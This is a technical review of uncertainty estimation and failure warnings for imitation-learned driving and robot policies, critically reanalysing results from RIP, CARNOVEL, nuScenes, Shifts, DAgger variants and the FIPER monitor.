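Every method learned from demonstrations in one simulated town, Town01. The tests used seven routes with turns that are not right angles, four with hills, five with roundabouts and eleven through a busy town. Each method was due to drive each route ten times, each time from a random initial simulator state. A drive counted as a success only if the car reached its destination without a collision or traffic violation. The drives were short, with RIP averaging about 100 metres on the turns and 170 metres in the busy town.

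The table gives success rates in percent, with the ± figures that Filos and colleagues published.

| Method | Turns | Hills | Roundabouts | Busy town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single deep imitative model | 74 ± 11 | 70 ± 11 | 20 ± 9 | 47 ± 15 |
| RIP, worst case | 87 ± 14 | 88 ± 13 | 42 ± 6 | 63 ± 5 |
| RIP, average | 84 ± 14 | 98 ± 8 | 38 ± 6 | 65 ± 23 |
| Ensemble, best case | 69 ± 9 | 75 ± 0 | 6 ± 10 | 51 ± 21 |
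| Baseline with the simulator's own data | 3 ± 6 | 5 ± 11 | 0 ± 0 | 65 ± 8 |

Both versions of RIP had a higher success rate than the single model in all four settings, but neither version beat the other in every setting. Filos and colleagues report that the single model had almost 100% success on the standard CARLA challenge when it was trained in Town01 and tested in Town02, another town with familiar kinds of road, so its poor results at roundabouts are not a sign of poor training.

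The best-case row is a useful control because that planner also uses an ensemble. It succeeded in only 6% of attempts at roundabouts, compared with 20% for the single model, so adding networks is not enough to improve the driving, and the rule for combining their scores matters a great deal. The comparison doesn't quite prove that awareness of uncertainty helps, though. Averaging several noisy scores gives a more accurate score, which could improve the driving even if the planner ignored the disagreement between the networks.

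The last row shows a version of learning by cheating, a method that normally trains a camera-based driver to copy a teacher with access to the simulator's internal state. Here the teacher drove, with perfect information about the scene. It did about as well as RIP in the busy town but almost always failed on the other three kinds of road. A likely reason is that the main difficulty in the busy town is traffic, which is easier to handle with exact positions, while the other routes have road shapes that the teacher never learned to follow.

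Infractions per kilometre were less consistent than success rates. On the hills, they fell from 6.9 for the single model to 1.8 for the worst-case version and 0.3 for the averaging version. But on the turns, the averaging version had more infractions than the single model (7.9 against 5.6), despite completing more drives. The spreads there are about as large as the difference, or larger, so the difference may well be noise.

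Gradient planning with several models is slow, which the benchmark results do not show, and Filos and colleagues list real-time use among the open questions. They tried choosing from a fixed library of 64 paths, made by grouping the autopilot's recorded trajectories. This was 20 times faster and worked equally well in familiar scenes, but noticeably worse in unfamiliar ones. That is unsurprising, since a library from a town without roundabouts may contain no path that fits one.

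### Ten starts on five roundabouts

Filos and colleagues call the ± figures standard errors, but they match the standard deviations across trials. The averaging version's figure on the hills, 97.5 ± 7.9 before rounding, is the mean and standard deviation that would result if the car completed all four routes in nine trials and three in the tenth. The standard error of a mean over ten trials is about a third of the standard deviation. With standard errors, the roundabout results are about 42 ± 2 for the worst-case version and 20 ± 3 for the single model.

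On this reading, the gap at roundabouts is about six times its standard error, far more than different starting conditions would explain. The gap on the turns, 87% versus 74%, is a little over twice its standard error. Either comparison could be misleading, because the trials repeat the same few routes.

We can recover the counts from the published means and deviations. At roundabouts, RIP's worst-case version completed two of the five routes in nine trials and three in the other. The single model completed one route in eight trials, none in one trial and two in another. We would expect these counts if RIP could reliably handle one more roundabout than the single model. More trials on the same five routes would shrink the error bars but provide little evidence about performance on a sixth roundabout. RIP also still needs to improve a lot, since the worst-case version failed in 29 of its 50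 attempts.

The demonstrations also limit the results, because the "expert" was CARLA's rule-based autopilot. The same was true in *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (2021), a later study that used RIP for comparison. The autopilot behaves much more uniformly than a population of human drivers, so CARNOVEL hardly tests whether the warning can distinguish disagreement between models from ordinary variety in expert behaviour. Narrow spreads around uniform behaviour could also exaggerate the variance of the scores, for the reason given in the one-metre example.

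*CARLA-Round* (2026) gives some idea of how much the simulator differs from real traffic. A trajectory predictor trained on 314 simulated roundabout trajectories had an average error of 0.312 metres on recordings of a real roundabout. A predictor trained on the real recordings had an error of 0.187 metres, but it also had 344 times as much data, so it is unclear how much of the difference is due to the simulator. According to the paper, rule-based drivers cannot reproduce the full variability of human driving.

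The autopilot also drove without random disturbances to its controls, so the recordings probably contain few examples of a car drifting towards the kerb and recovering. Some of the failures in CARNOVEL may therefore have started with a small drift on a familiar stretch of road, and the success rates do not distinguish these failures from those caused by the road's shape.

A model with one parameter setting can sometimes drive in an unfamiliar town. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) describes a single policy, cloned from about 3.3 hours of autopilot driving, that also drove in a town absent from its training data. It sometimes returned to the road after large deviations, although the data contained no recoveries. The evidence is informal, because there was no other traffic and systematic tests have not yet been done. *Learning Direct Control Policies with Flow Matching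 for Autonomous Driving* (2026) sets out a more controlled design, with 400 test drives on kinds of road included in training, such as roundabouts, and 100 on kinds held out of it, such as motorways.

### Four seconds before a crash

To test the warning, Filos and colleagues collected 50 scenes for each method in which the car went on to crash. They measured the method's uncertainty four seconds before impact, an interval based on research into drivers' braking reactions. They used the variance of the log-likelihoods for RIP and the negative log-likelihood for the single model, which is its score for the plan with the sign reversed. They concluded that RIP's variance was useful for predicting a crash but the single model's negative log-likelihood was not.

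The single model's failure fits the earlier argument that the best plan's score mainly reflects how narrow the predicted spreads are. The alarm is also based on the most favourable score the planner could find. RIP has a similar handicap because it prefers plans on which the models agree, but the variance was still informative after this selection, which is to the method's credit.

However, the test started from crashes rather than unfamiliar scenes, and a car can crash at an ordinary junction or pass safely through a strange one. Each method also had its own 50 crashes, so the two signals were tested on different scenes.

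A bigger gap is that Filos and colleagues report no false-alarm rate. A constant alarm would catch all 50 crashes, and at the roundabouts, where 58% of the worst-case version's drives failed, it would be right more often than wrong. A fair test would also measure the variance on uneventful drives, preferably on the same roads. The variance may pass such a test, and Filos and colleagues trusted it enough to use it in a version of RIP that asks the expert for help.

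The comparison also tested only one of the many quantities that a single network could supply, the score of the chosen plan, which was a poor warning signal for this model. It did not test the density of the network's internal features or gradients with respect to its weights, which earlier results suggest are better candidates.

### A planner without an ensemble

*Distribution-aware Goal Prediction and Conformant Model-based Planning for Safe Autonomous Driving* (Francis, Chen and colleagues, 2022) is the most direct follow-up on CARNOVEL. Its planner succeeded on 83% of turns, 100% of hills, 80% of roundabouts and 76% of drives in the busy town. These success rates are close to RIP's on turns and hills, somewhat better in the busy town, and nearly twice as high at roundabouts.

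The system achieved this without an ensemble or any estimate of model uncertainty. One part extracts obstacles and road features from the camera image. Another predicts the position an expert would reach after a fixed time, and a controller with an explicit model of the car's motion computes how to get there. The system expresses the predicted position as a distance along the planned route and an offset to the side. In these coordinates, a roundabout looks more like an ordinary curved road, which may explain much of the improvement.

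Francis and colleagues seem to have copied the 2020 figures for RIP and the single deep imitative model, since theirs are identical apart from apparent typing errors. Their study is therefore not a replication of RIP. The systems also used different sensors, so the whole difference between them cannot be credited to one design choice.

Even so, the result limits what we can conclude from the success rates. A planner can drive well on an unfamiliar road because its design generalises, without detecting that the road is unfamiliar. The gain from RIP therefore shows that combining scores helps one family of models to drive, but it provides little evidence about whether a model needs several parameter settings to recognise novelty. The planner of Francis and colleagues still failed one roundabout attempt in five, and it does not estimate model uncertainty, which could warn of those failures.

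### Warnings in another simulator

Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024) tested warnings more thoroughly in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, and they did count false alarms. They used the Udacity driving simulator and small networks that predict a steering angle from a camera image. A human driver supplied more than 32,000 demonstration images, all from sunny weather. The warning signal was the variance of the predicted steering angles, which is simpler than RIP's variance of trajectory scores.

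The tests covered 265 failures in which a car left the track. Some occurred in extreme conditions, such as snow at night, others in milder rain, fog or snow, and a third group in sunshine with networks the researchers had deliberately made faulty. The researchers applied the detectors to existing recordings of these drives, so the ensembles were not steering when the car failed.

The experiments also included two detectors without ensembles for comparison. One is an autoencoder, a separate network that learns to compress and reconstruct the training images and raises an alarm when it reconstructs a new image badly. The other uses attention maps, which show the parts of the image that most influence the driving network.

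They summarised each detector with an $F_3$ score, which combines the share of failures caught (recall) with the share of alarms that are correct (precision) and gives much more weight to recall. A detector can therefore score well despite many false alarms. For example, one that catches every failure but is right in only 20% of its alarms scores 71 out of 100.

| Detector | Extreme weather | Milder weather | Faulty networks | Average |
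|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 5 | 87 | 89 | 93 | 90 |
| Ensemble of 10 | 87 | 93 | 95 | 92 |
| Ensemble of 50 | 100 | 90 | 93 | 94 |
| Dropout, 32 passes | 71 | 67 | 90 | 76 |
| Autoencoder | 92 | 76 | 57 | 75 |
| Attention maps | 66 | 47 | 84 | 66 |

Ensembles had the best average scores by a clear margin, which supports using disagreement between networks as a warning. The scores are probably somewhat too high, because Grewal and colleagues chose the best configurations and thresholds using the same failures on which they report results. Failures were also harder to predict further in advance. The five-network ensemble's score fell from 96 at one second before failure to 80 at three seconds, which they consider enough time to avoid a failure at 30 miles per hour.

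In extreme weather, the five-network ensemble caught every failure, but only 42% of its alarms were correct. The autoencoder caught 95% of failures, and 72% of its alarms were correct. An ensemble needed 50 networks to do better than the autoencoder. The abstract's claim that ensembles detected most failures without any false alarms therefore does not hold for small ensembles in extreme weather.

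An ensemble of five networks needed only 2.5 milliseconds per image, compared with 12.8 for the autoencoder and 13.6 for dropout with 32 passes. But each network was only about 4.7 megabytes and just had to predict a steering angle, so this is weak evidence about whether RIP, which reruns all its models at every step of a search, could plan in real time.

The autoencoder is relevant to the broad claim that a single parameter estimate cannot flag unfamiliar scenes, because it has only one such estimate and does not represent uncertainty about it. It still recognised extreme weather better than five or ten driving networks did, presumably because such scenes look very different from sunny ones. It did badly with the faulty networks, where the weather was familiar and the danger came from the driving. Because it is an additional model of the images, its results do not show what can be detected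 with the driving network alone.

The attention maps come closer to doing so, because they are computed from a single driving network. With a threshold set for an expected false alarm rate of 5% in ordinary driving, they caught 95% of the failures with faulty networks and 94% of those in extreme weather. Precision was only 43% and 19%, respectively, too low for a practical alarm, and computing the maps took about 100 times as long as running an ensemble.

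## Tests on recorded real driving

Recordings of real traffic, or logs, contain the variety of human driving that CARLA's autopilot lacks. Researchers give a model the first few seconds of a recording, have it predict the next few, and compare the prediction with what the driver did. The usual measure is the average displacement error,

$$\text{ADE}(y) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert s_t - s_t^*\rVert,$$

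where $s_t$ is the predicted position at step $t$ and $s_t^*$ is the recorded one. If the recordings carry labels such as the city or the weather, researchers can also test whether a model is more uncertain in conditions it never trained on.

A log cannot show whether the model's plan would have led to a crash, because no car carries out the plan. Other drivers never react to it, and small errors never build up. A log also contains only one of the paths an expert might have taken. If the recorded driver turned left, a safe right turn gets a large error. A plan that closely follows the recorded path gets a small error even if it clips the kerb. Many studies reduce the penalty on safe alternatives by letting the model offer several paths and counting only the error of the best one.

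### RIP on nuScenes

nuScenes is a public collection of drives in Boston and Singapore. Filos and colleagues used 2,073 test scenes from Boston and 1,189 from Singapore to compare RIP with a single deep imitative model. The dataset's prediction challenge supplies no goals, so each planner simply looked for the plan with the best imitation score. In Boston, the average error was 3.64 metres for the single model, 3.39 for the averaging version of RIP and 3.29 for the worst-case version. The error at the end of the path fell from 8.22 metres for the single model to 7.45 for the worst-case version.

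The optimistic baseline had an average error of 3.53 metres in Boston. Its improvement over the single model was about a third of the worst-case version's, so some of the gain probably comes from having more networks rather than from caution. But at CARNOVEL's roundabouts, the optimistic baseline did worse than the single model.

Filos and colleagues could not control how the challenge divides its scenes, and they say they cannot guarantee any shift between training and testing. The result is evidence that RIP predicts ordinary held-out driving better, but it does not show whether RIP can detect unfamiliar scenes.

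### RIP's variance and the size of the error

Distelzweig, Look and colleagues (2024) tested RIP's warning signal on nuScenes in *Entropy-Based Uncertainty Modeling for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving*. They built seven ensembles of three members each from three existing trajectory predictors, using separate training for some ensembles and dropout for others. They measured how strongly each kind of uncertainty correlated with the error of the best of five predicted paths.

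RIP's variance had a correlation of only 0.04 to 0.17 with the error. The researchers' own measure, the entropy of the averaged prediction, had a correlation of 0.21 to 0.39, and the epistemic part of that entropy, the mutual information, had one of 0.21 to 0.28. They estimated the entropy by fitting a mixture of Gaussians to each member's predicted endpoints and drawing samples. The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in error that a straight-line fit explains, so the best of these measures explains about 15% and RIP's variance at most 3%.

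In ordinary scenes, the entropy of a single predictor's output had a correlation of 0.15 to 0.27 with error. This was higher than the correlation for the ensemble's RIP variance in five of six comparisons between a single predictor and an ensemble of the same type. Entropy was therefore usually the better guide to error in these scenes, even though it has no term for model uncertainty.

This comparison may be a little unfair to RIP. Distelzweig and colleagues object that RIP's variance requires the future trajectory, which suggests that they calculated it for the path the vehicle actually took. A planner calculates the variance for its own plan, so it does not need the future trajectory. The low correlations are therefore evidence that the formula is a poor guide to prediction error, but they do not directly test the alarm as RIP would use it.

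In another test, the researchers used an ensemble of three different predictors and altered the scenes in four ways, for example by deleting lane information or part of the vehicles' past movements. In three of the four altered sets, the median mutual information exceeded the upper quartile for the original scenes. Aleatoric uncertainty also rose, but it separated altered scenes from original ones less clearly. These results support using disagreement between predictors to detect unfamiliar inputs, although the alterations imitate faults in perception, which may be easier to detect than a new kind of road.

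Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Unravelling uncertainty in trajectory prediction using a non-parametric approach*, use real road layouts to show why entropy suits choices between routes better than variance. A driver may be equally likely to go left or right at both a fork and a T-junction. The possible endpoints are further apart at the T-junction, so the variance is larger there, but the entropy is the same. On the INTERACTION dataset of recorded traffic, they trace high aleatoric uncertainty mainly to differences between drivers and to unknown destinations. They also warn that a model will treat normal driving on an unfamiliar road as rare behaviour if it has not learned to adapt to new lane layouts.

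### From Moscow to Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor

In *Shifts*, Malinin, Gal and colleagues (2021) published a much larger dataset with a labelled shift. It contains 600,000 scenes from the test fleet of the Russian company Yandex. Each scene has five seconds of past movement and five seconds of future movement to predict. The standard training set has 388,406 scenes from Moscow without rain, sleet or snow. The test set has 26,865 more scenes of that kind and 9,939 from Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor, some with precipitation.

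The task is to predict the movements of other vehicles rather than plan the car's own. Malinin and colleagues used two kinds of model, the deep imitative model and a simpler probabilistic form of behavioural cloning, either alone or in ensembles of five. The error in the table is the average displacement of the best of up to five predicted paths. The AUROC measures how well the uncertainty score distinguishes the new cities from Moscow. The last column, explained below, measures how well the score identifies bad predictions, and lower is better.

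| Model | Error in Moscow (m) | Error in new cities (m) | AUROC for the shift | Retention area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning, 1 model | 0.829 | 1.084 | 52.8% | 12.91 |
| Behavioural cloning, 5 models | 0.777 | 1.014 | 52.1% | 10.57 |
| Deep imitative model, 1 model | 0.759 | 0.942 | 51.8% | 14.32 |
| Deep imitative model, 5 models | 0.728 | 0.918 | 50.9% | 15.16 |

Errors were 24% to 31% larger in the new cities, so the shift clearly affected the predictions. Yet the uncertainty scores barely distinguished those cities from Moscow, and using five models instead of one did not help. The score was not RIP's variance, however, so this result is weaker evidence against RIP as a detector of unfamiliar scenes than it seems.

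An appendix to the paper describes the score. Each of the $K$ models generates ten paths, and every model then scores every path. The system averages each path's log-likelihood over the models and keeps the five paths with the highest averages. The uncertainty is the average of those five values with the sign reversed:

$$U(x) = -\frac{1}{5}\sum_{d=1}^{5}\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log q(y^{(d)} \mid x;\theta_k).$$

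Suppose three models score a path at 60, 60 and 60 in one scene and at 90, 60 and 30 in another. The average is 60 in both, so the path contributes the same amount to $U$, but RIP's variance would be 0 in the first scene and 600 in the second. With one model, $U$ is close to the negative log-likelihood that failed to predict crashes in CARNOVEL. With five models, $U$ averages such scores, so disagreement between them can cancel out.

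A variant of the score subtracts the standard deviation from the mean, so disagreement raises the uncertainty. With five models, its AUROC was 51.4% for behavioural cloning and 51.2% for the deep imitative model. This comes closer to testing disagreement, but the variant still includes the likelihood, which may vary so much between ordinary scenes that it hides the effect of disagreement. Adding dropout to the ensembles did not help much, and the best result for any version was 54.5%. The Shifts result therefore shows that a combined likelihood cannot reliably detect a new city, but it leaves open whether RIP's variance could.

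The task may also be hard for any detector. The models receive a grid showing the map and the positions and movements of road users, not camera images, so snow can affect the input only indirectly, for example through how vehicles move. Many vehicles in a new city also behave just like those in Moscow. A parked car in Tel Aviv probably looks much like one in Moscow, and the full evaluation set has over 430,000 vehicles tagged as stationary, compared with about 56,000 tagged as moving left or right.

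Malinin and colleagues suggest that aleatoric uncertainty is high in both kinds of place. It may be high partly because they deliberately included more scenes in which the fleet's own prediction system made mistakes.

### Ranking the errors

Malinin and colleagues also asked whether the models were most uncertain when their predictions were worst. They measured this with a retention curve. To draw it, they replaced a model's predictions with the correct answers one at a time, starting with the most uncertain, and plotted the average error against the share of predictions the model still made itself. A smaller area under the curve is better.

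Suppose four predictions have errors of 10, 4, 1 and 1, an average of 4. If the assistant replaces them in that order, the average falls to 1.5, 0.5, 0.25 and 0, and the area under the curve is 1.06. In the opposite order, the average falls to 3.75, 3.5, 2.5 and 0, and the area is 2.94. A random order gives an expected area of 2, half the average error. The area also shrinks if the predictions become more accurate, so it measures accuracy and uncertainty together.

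The areas in the table use a likelihood-based error measure, which places a Gaussian of fixed width around each predicted path and computes the density that the weighted mixture assigns to the recorded path. The area is 12.91 for the single behavioural cloning model and 14.32 for the single imitative model, whereas a random order would give about 34 and 28 respectively. The scores were therefore quite useful for identifying bad predictions, even though they could hardly detect a new city. Part of this task is probably easy, because a model only has to be more certain about parked cars than about moving ones.

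An ensemble of five models reduced the area for behavioural cloning by 18% but the average error by only 4%, so most of the gain came from a better ranking. For the deep imitative model, the ensemble increased the area by 6% and the average error by 2%. The ensemble improved the area for both kinds of model when error was measured as the average displacement weighted by the model's confidence in each path. However, Malinin and colleagues point out that a model can score well on this measure by predicting a path straight ahead at a T-junction, midway between the two real options. So it is unclear whether the ensemble helped the imitative model in cases where several paths are plausible.

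### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong predictions

The same paper includes a weather task in which measures of disagreement did detect the shift. The models were ensembles of ten sets of decision trees, trained on data from tropical, dry and mild climates between September and early April. The shifted test data came from snowy and polar climates between May and July. In the precipitation-type task, mutual information and two similar measures of disagreement distinguished the shifted data with an AUROC of about 83%, compared with 66% to 67% for total uncertainty. In the temperature task, the best measure of disagreement reached 80%, compared with 66% for total variance.

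Total uncertainty was nevertheless better at identifying bad predictions. Malinin and colleagues scored each measure from 0 to 100 on how well it separated acceptable predictions from unacceptable ones. For precipitation, the best measure of total uncertainty scored 58.2 and mutual information 57.0. For temperature, total variance scored 52.4 and the best measure of disagreement 50.4. These differences are small but in the direction expected from theory. If the posterior is right, the expected squared error of the averaged prediction equals the total variance, so ranking by the epistemic part alone misses errors that come from noise in familiar conditions.

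Detecting an unfamiliar input is therefore a different task from detecting a wrong prediction. The next five seconds of a parked car in Tel Aviv are easy to predict, even though the city is unfamiliar. In Moscow, which is familiar, the model could easily choose the wrong turn for a car approaching a junction without signalling. An engineer deciding which new recordings to collect would want unfamiliar cases, while one deciding how much to trust a prediction would also want to know about ambiguous ones.

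A single model's uncertainty can also rank errors almost no better than chance. In the temperature task, a single model's predicted variance gave a retention area of 2.32, while a random order would give about 2.33, assuming that the area uses squared error, as its size suggests. The ensemble's total variance gave 1.34, compared with about 2.00 for a random order. This is stronger evidence for ensembles than any of the paper's driving results, although decision trees may extrapolate quite differently from neural networks.

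The contrast with the driving task does not show that disagreement would have detected the new cities as well, because the two tasks used different models, inputs and measures. A polar summer may also be much further from the training data than a street in Ann Arbor.

### Gradients from one frozen network

De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis (2026), in *Forecasting the Past*, detected the shift in the same driving data much better without an ensemble. They start with a trained trajectory predictor, in which an encoder turns the scene into features and a decoder turns the features into future paths. They then freeze the encoder and train a second decoder on the same recordings.

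The idea is to measure how much the network's internal values would have to change to fit what a vehicle actually did. That requires a known outcome, but the future is unknown when the car is driving. The researchers therefore split the observed past into two halves. The encoder receives the first half and the surrounding scene, and the new decoder predicts the second half, which the car has already observed. The detector then computes

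$$S = \big\lVert \nabla_{h}\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{past}} \big\rVert_2,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{past}}$ is the negative log-likelihood of the second half and $h$ is the input to the new decoder's last layer. The score is the length of the gradient, so it is large if a small change in $h$ would greatly change the loss.

The score reached an AUROC of 71.0% on Shifts, while the loss itself reached only 51%. A simplified case shows how the two can differ. Suppose the decoder predicts a position with mean $\mu = w \cdot h$ and a fixed spread $\sigma$. Leaving out a constant,

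$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \log\sigma, \qquad \lVert\nabla_h \mathcal{L}\rVert = \lVert w\rVert\,\frac{|y-\mu|}{\sigma^2}.$$

An error of one metre with a spread of one metre gives a loss of 0.5. An error of 24 centimetres with a spread of 10 centimetres gives almost the same loss but a gradient about 24 times larger. The gradient therefore responds strongly to errors that are large for a confident prediction. It also rises when the spreads are narrow and the errors are ordinary, so a high score does not necessarily mean the scene is unfamiliar.

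The AUROC depended heavily on where the researchers took the gradient. The gradient with respect to the last layer gave 71%, compared with 60.2% for the encoder's features and 58.7% for all the parameters. If they chose the last layer because of these results, 71% may be slightly optimistic. An earlier method that fitted a mixture of Gaussians to a predictor's features reached 56.8%.

De Vita and colleagues also tested the method on Argoverse, another collection of recorded driving. They removed one kind of movement from the training data and checked whether the detector could recognise it later. The AUROC was 71.3% for right turns, 70.3% for left turns and 79.2% for vehicles whose top speed was above the median. Three standard detectors that used the encoder's features scored between 53% and 61% on the turns, and at most 71% on the faster vehicles.

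The Argoverse results are less reliable than those on Shifts. They varied more between runs, and the unfamiliar movements often had lower gradients than the familiar ones. An alarm that goes off at high gradients would miss such cases, so an engineer would need to know in advance whether high or low gradients indicate an unfamiliar movement. De Vita and colleagues suspect that training did not converge properly after they removed so much data.

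In a highway simulator, the score predicted a planner's collisions one second ahead with a rounded AUROC of at least 96% at intersections, roundabouts and merges. It took about 3 to 4 milliseconds to calculate. But the detector had to distinguish drives that ended in a crash from safe ones, which is easier to score than novelty and may be an easier task. The traffic was also simulated rather than recorded.

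An AUROC of 71% is still too low for a dependable alarm. If the scores for familiar and unfamiliar scenes followed two bell curves of equal width, a threshold with a 5% false-alarm rate would catch only about 19% of the unfamiliar scenes. De Vita and colleagues also took their figures for RIP from the Shifts paper, where the score was a combined likelihood, so their result does not show that gradients work better than disagreement between models.

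This result does count against the broad claim that a single parameter estimate cannot flag unfamiliar scenes. The predictor and the added decoder each have one parameter setting, and neither represents uncertainty about its own parameters. Although the added decoder could be considered a second model, it learns from the same recordings and relies on the frozen network's features, so those features must contain some information about the shift. The detector also checks a prediction against movement already observed, which a plan's likelihood does not include. The result is consistent with the earlier proof, which covers only the spread of the predicted distribution.

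### A predicted spread inside a planner

*Mimir* (Xing, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) uses a single network's uncertainty to influence driving rather than to raise an alarm. The network predicts a goal, which is where the car should be in four seconds, and a spread for each of the goal's coordinates. Another part of the network converts the spread into a weight between 0 and 1. This weight multiplies the information the planner receives from the goal, so the planner can learn to rely less on an uncertain goal.

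The researchers tested the planner on two benchmarks that are slightly closer to real driving than a comparison with a recorded path. Navtest's score includes collisions and departures from the drivable area, but the surrounding vehicles repeat their recorded movements whatever the car does. Navhard adds a second stage with artificial follow-up scenes that start from slightly altered positions, so the planner also has to handle situations the recorded driver never reached. Xing and colleagues call this a "pseudo closed-loop" assessment.

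The reported driving score is up to 20% better than the previous best. That figure compares whole systems, so it does not show how much the predicted spread contributed. The spread estimates aleatoric uncertainty, so it may not widen in an unfamiliar scene. Navtest's scenes are too similar to the training data to test whether it does.

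## Trials in which the warning stops the machine or calls the expert

When a car detects an unfamiliar roundabout, the usual options are to stop, slow down or hand control to an expert. The kind of uncertainty affects which of these will help. At the familiar junction, where half the drivers turn left, an expert cannot predict the next driver's turn any better than the model can. At the roundabout, an expert knows what to do and can also supply a recording for the model to learn from. A good trigger would therefore call the expert at the roundabout but not at the junction.

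### Learners that share control with an expert

The earliest of these trials took place during training and built on DAgger, an algorithm that runs a partly trained model, called the novice, alongside an expert. At each step a rule decides whose action the machine carries out, and the expert's action goes into the training data either way. The novice learns how to act in states that its own mistakes lead to, which are mostly missing from ordinary demonstrations. In the basic version the rule is a weighted coin toss that increasingly favours the novice as training goes on, so a poor novice may be in control at a dangerous moment.

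Menda, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer (2017), in *DropoutDAgger*, replaced the coin toss with a rule based on Monte Carlo dropout. With dropout left on, $N$ passes over the same observation give $N$ actions $a_j$. The rule then calculates the share of them that fall within a distance $\tau$ of the expert's action:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big\{\lVert a_{\text{expert}} - a_j\rVert \le \tau\big\}.$$

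The novice acts only if $\hat p$ reaches a threshold $p$. A grid search on a simulated running robot gave $\tau = 0.3$ and $p = 0.6$, so with ten passes, at least six actions had to be within 0.3 of the expert's.

Menda and colleagues tested the rule on that robot and on a simulated car that had to find its way out of a room using very noisy distance readings. They called a system safe if the novice and expert together earned about as much reward as the expert alone. DropoutDAgger met this standard on both tasks without slowing the novice's learning. They also tested a rule without dropout, which checked only whether the novice's single action was close to the expert's. This rule lost reward on the running task. On the car task it was safe, but the novice learned less well. Dropout seems to have helped, but the rule without it used a $\tau$ of 0.6 on the running task, so the two rules also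 differed in strictness.

This rule needs the expert's action at every step to compare with the novice's, so it can't work as an alarm once the expert has left. The comparison catches a novice that is confidently wrong, which a signal computed from the novice alone would miss.

In *HG-DAgger* (2018), Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues let the human decide when to take over. They argued that frequent switches of control feel like steering lag to a driver and make the demonstrations worse. In their task, a car had to weave between stationary cars placed about 30 metres apart on a two-lane road. The human took the wheel when the novice seemed to be in danger and gave it back once the car was safe.

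The novice was an ensemble, and its "doubt" combined the variances of the members' steering and speed commands into one number. Doubt did not affect control, but the system recorded it at each takeover. The threshold was the average of the last quarter of these records, made when the novice was closest to its final form.

Kelly and colleagues then started the finished model from simulated states on either side of the threshold. It had 0.6 collisions and 0.6 road departures per kilometre from states with low doubt, compared with 7.5 and 12.1 from states with high doubt. Some of the difference may come from states that are hard for any driver, because the researchers point out that experts tend to avoid risky states, so dangerous states are also rare in the data.

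An average is also a lenient threshold for an alarm. If the recorded doubt values were spread evenly around the average, about half of the takeovers used to calculate it happened while doubt was below the threshold, so the alarm would not have sounded.

The team also trained and tested models on a real car with simulated obstacles. Over roughly a kilometre of driving per method, the new method had no collisions or road departures, DAgger had one of each, and behavioural cloning had one collision and six departures. Kelly and colleagues warn against reading much into so little data. Zero events in one kilometre would be unsurprising even at a true rate of two per kilometre. The drives tested the trained policy rather than the alarm, because the team left using doubt to switch to a safer controller for future work.

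### Asking during the drive

Cui, Isele and colleagues (2019), in *Uncertainty-Aware Data Aggregation for Deep Imitation Learning*, used uncertainty to decide when a human took control. They ran an existing driving network 20 times per camera image with dropout switched on. The uncertainty score combined the entropy of the 20 outputs, their typical distance from the most common output, the share that differed from it, and the change since the previous image. The human took over when the sum of recent scores passed a threshold. An engineer can choose such a threshold by plotting the share of infractions caught against the share of false alarms and picking an acceptable point on the curve.

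Twelve people drove in the CARLA simulator for a total of two hours under each of three conditions. In the first, the network handed control to the driver when it was uncertain. In the second, control switched at random. In the third, the human drove while the system added noise to the steering. The researchers then trained a model on each set of recordings plus the same starter data, and tested each model at intersections.

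| Data collection | Infraction rate during collection | Success in training town | Success in new town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random switching | 20.1% | 58% | 44% |
| Added noise | 19.5% | 73% | 51% |
| Switching when uncertain | 13.8% | 74% | 61% |

Switching when uncertain made data collection safer and gave the best model in the new town, though in the training town it barely beat added noise. A separate test supports using the score to choose data. Adding the most uncertain part of an existing set of recordings to the starter data gave 51% success in the new town, compared with 34% for a random selection of the same size.

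The score was much less sensitive to novelty. Its median was 0.788 in the training town and 0.820 in the new one. It was higher for right turns in the training town with familiar weather and no traffic (0.868) than for following the road in the new town with unfamiliar weather and traffic (0.740). The kind of manoeuvre affected the score more than the unfamiliarity of the place did, so many of the requests probably came from difficult but familiar turns.

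The adaptive version of RIP, which Filos and colleagues introduced in 2020, uses disagreement within an ensemble instead. After choosing a plan, the system compares the variance of the models' scores for it with a fixed threshold. If the variance is higher, the system asks the expert for a demonstration, adds it to its data and updates the models. Filos and colleagues present this as a way to adapt to new roads with few demonstrations, and say that forgetting earlier skills is an open problem. Like RIP's warning, the request may not be triggered, because the planner favours plans that the models agree on. Better driving afterwards is only weak evidence that the requests were well timed, since demonstrations on a new road would help even if the system asked for them at random.

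### Predicting failure from two signals

Many current robot policies are generative, meaning they sample a short sequence of actions from a learned distribution. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) introduces FIPER, a monitor for such policies. It needs one trained policy, a small added network and a few recordings of successful runs, but no examples of failure.

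One of its two signals measures how unfamiliar an observation is. The researchers feed the policy's internal features to a network with fixed random weights, then train a second network to reproduce the first one's outputs on successful runs. The second network is accurate for familiar observations and tends to be wrong for unfamiliar ones, so the size of its error serves as a novelty score.

The other signal measures the spread of the policy's actions. The monitor samples many action sequences for the same observation, sorts the predicted positions into bins and computes the entropy at each future step. The entropy stays fairly low when the samples fall into two tight groups, such as left and right around an obstacle. The monitor sums each signal over a short window and raises an alarm only if both sums exceed their thresholds.

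Römer and colleagues tested FIPER on three simulated tasks and two real ones, folding a rope and pushing a chair. They caused failures by changing conditions such as block sizes and starting positions. FIPER's average accuracy, with successful and failed runs weighted equally, was 78%, compared with 69% for the best of four earlier methods. In failed runs, its alarms came on average after 30% of the maximum running time. FIPER was not the best on every task. The 78% may also be a little optimistic, because the researchers chose FIPER's window length and threshold type based on results from the same tasks, as they did for the rival methods.

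Requiring both signals, as FIPER does, greatly reduced false alarms. FIPER caught 91% of failures and flagged 35% of successful runs. With the same thresholds, an alarm triggered by either signal caught every failure but flagged 95% of successful runs. Novelty alone predicts failure poorly because a policy can often cope with an unfamiliar scene.

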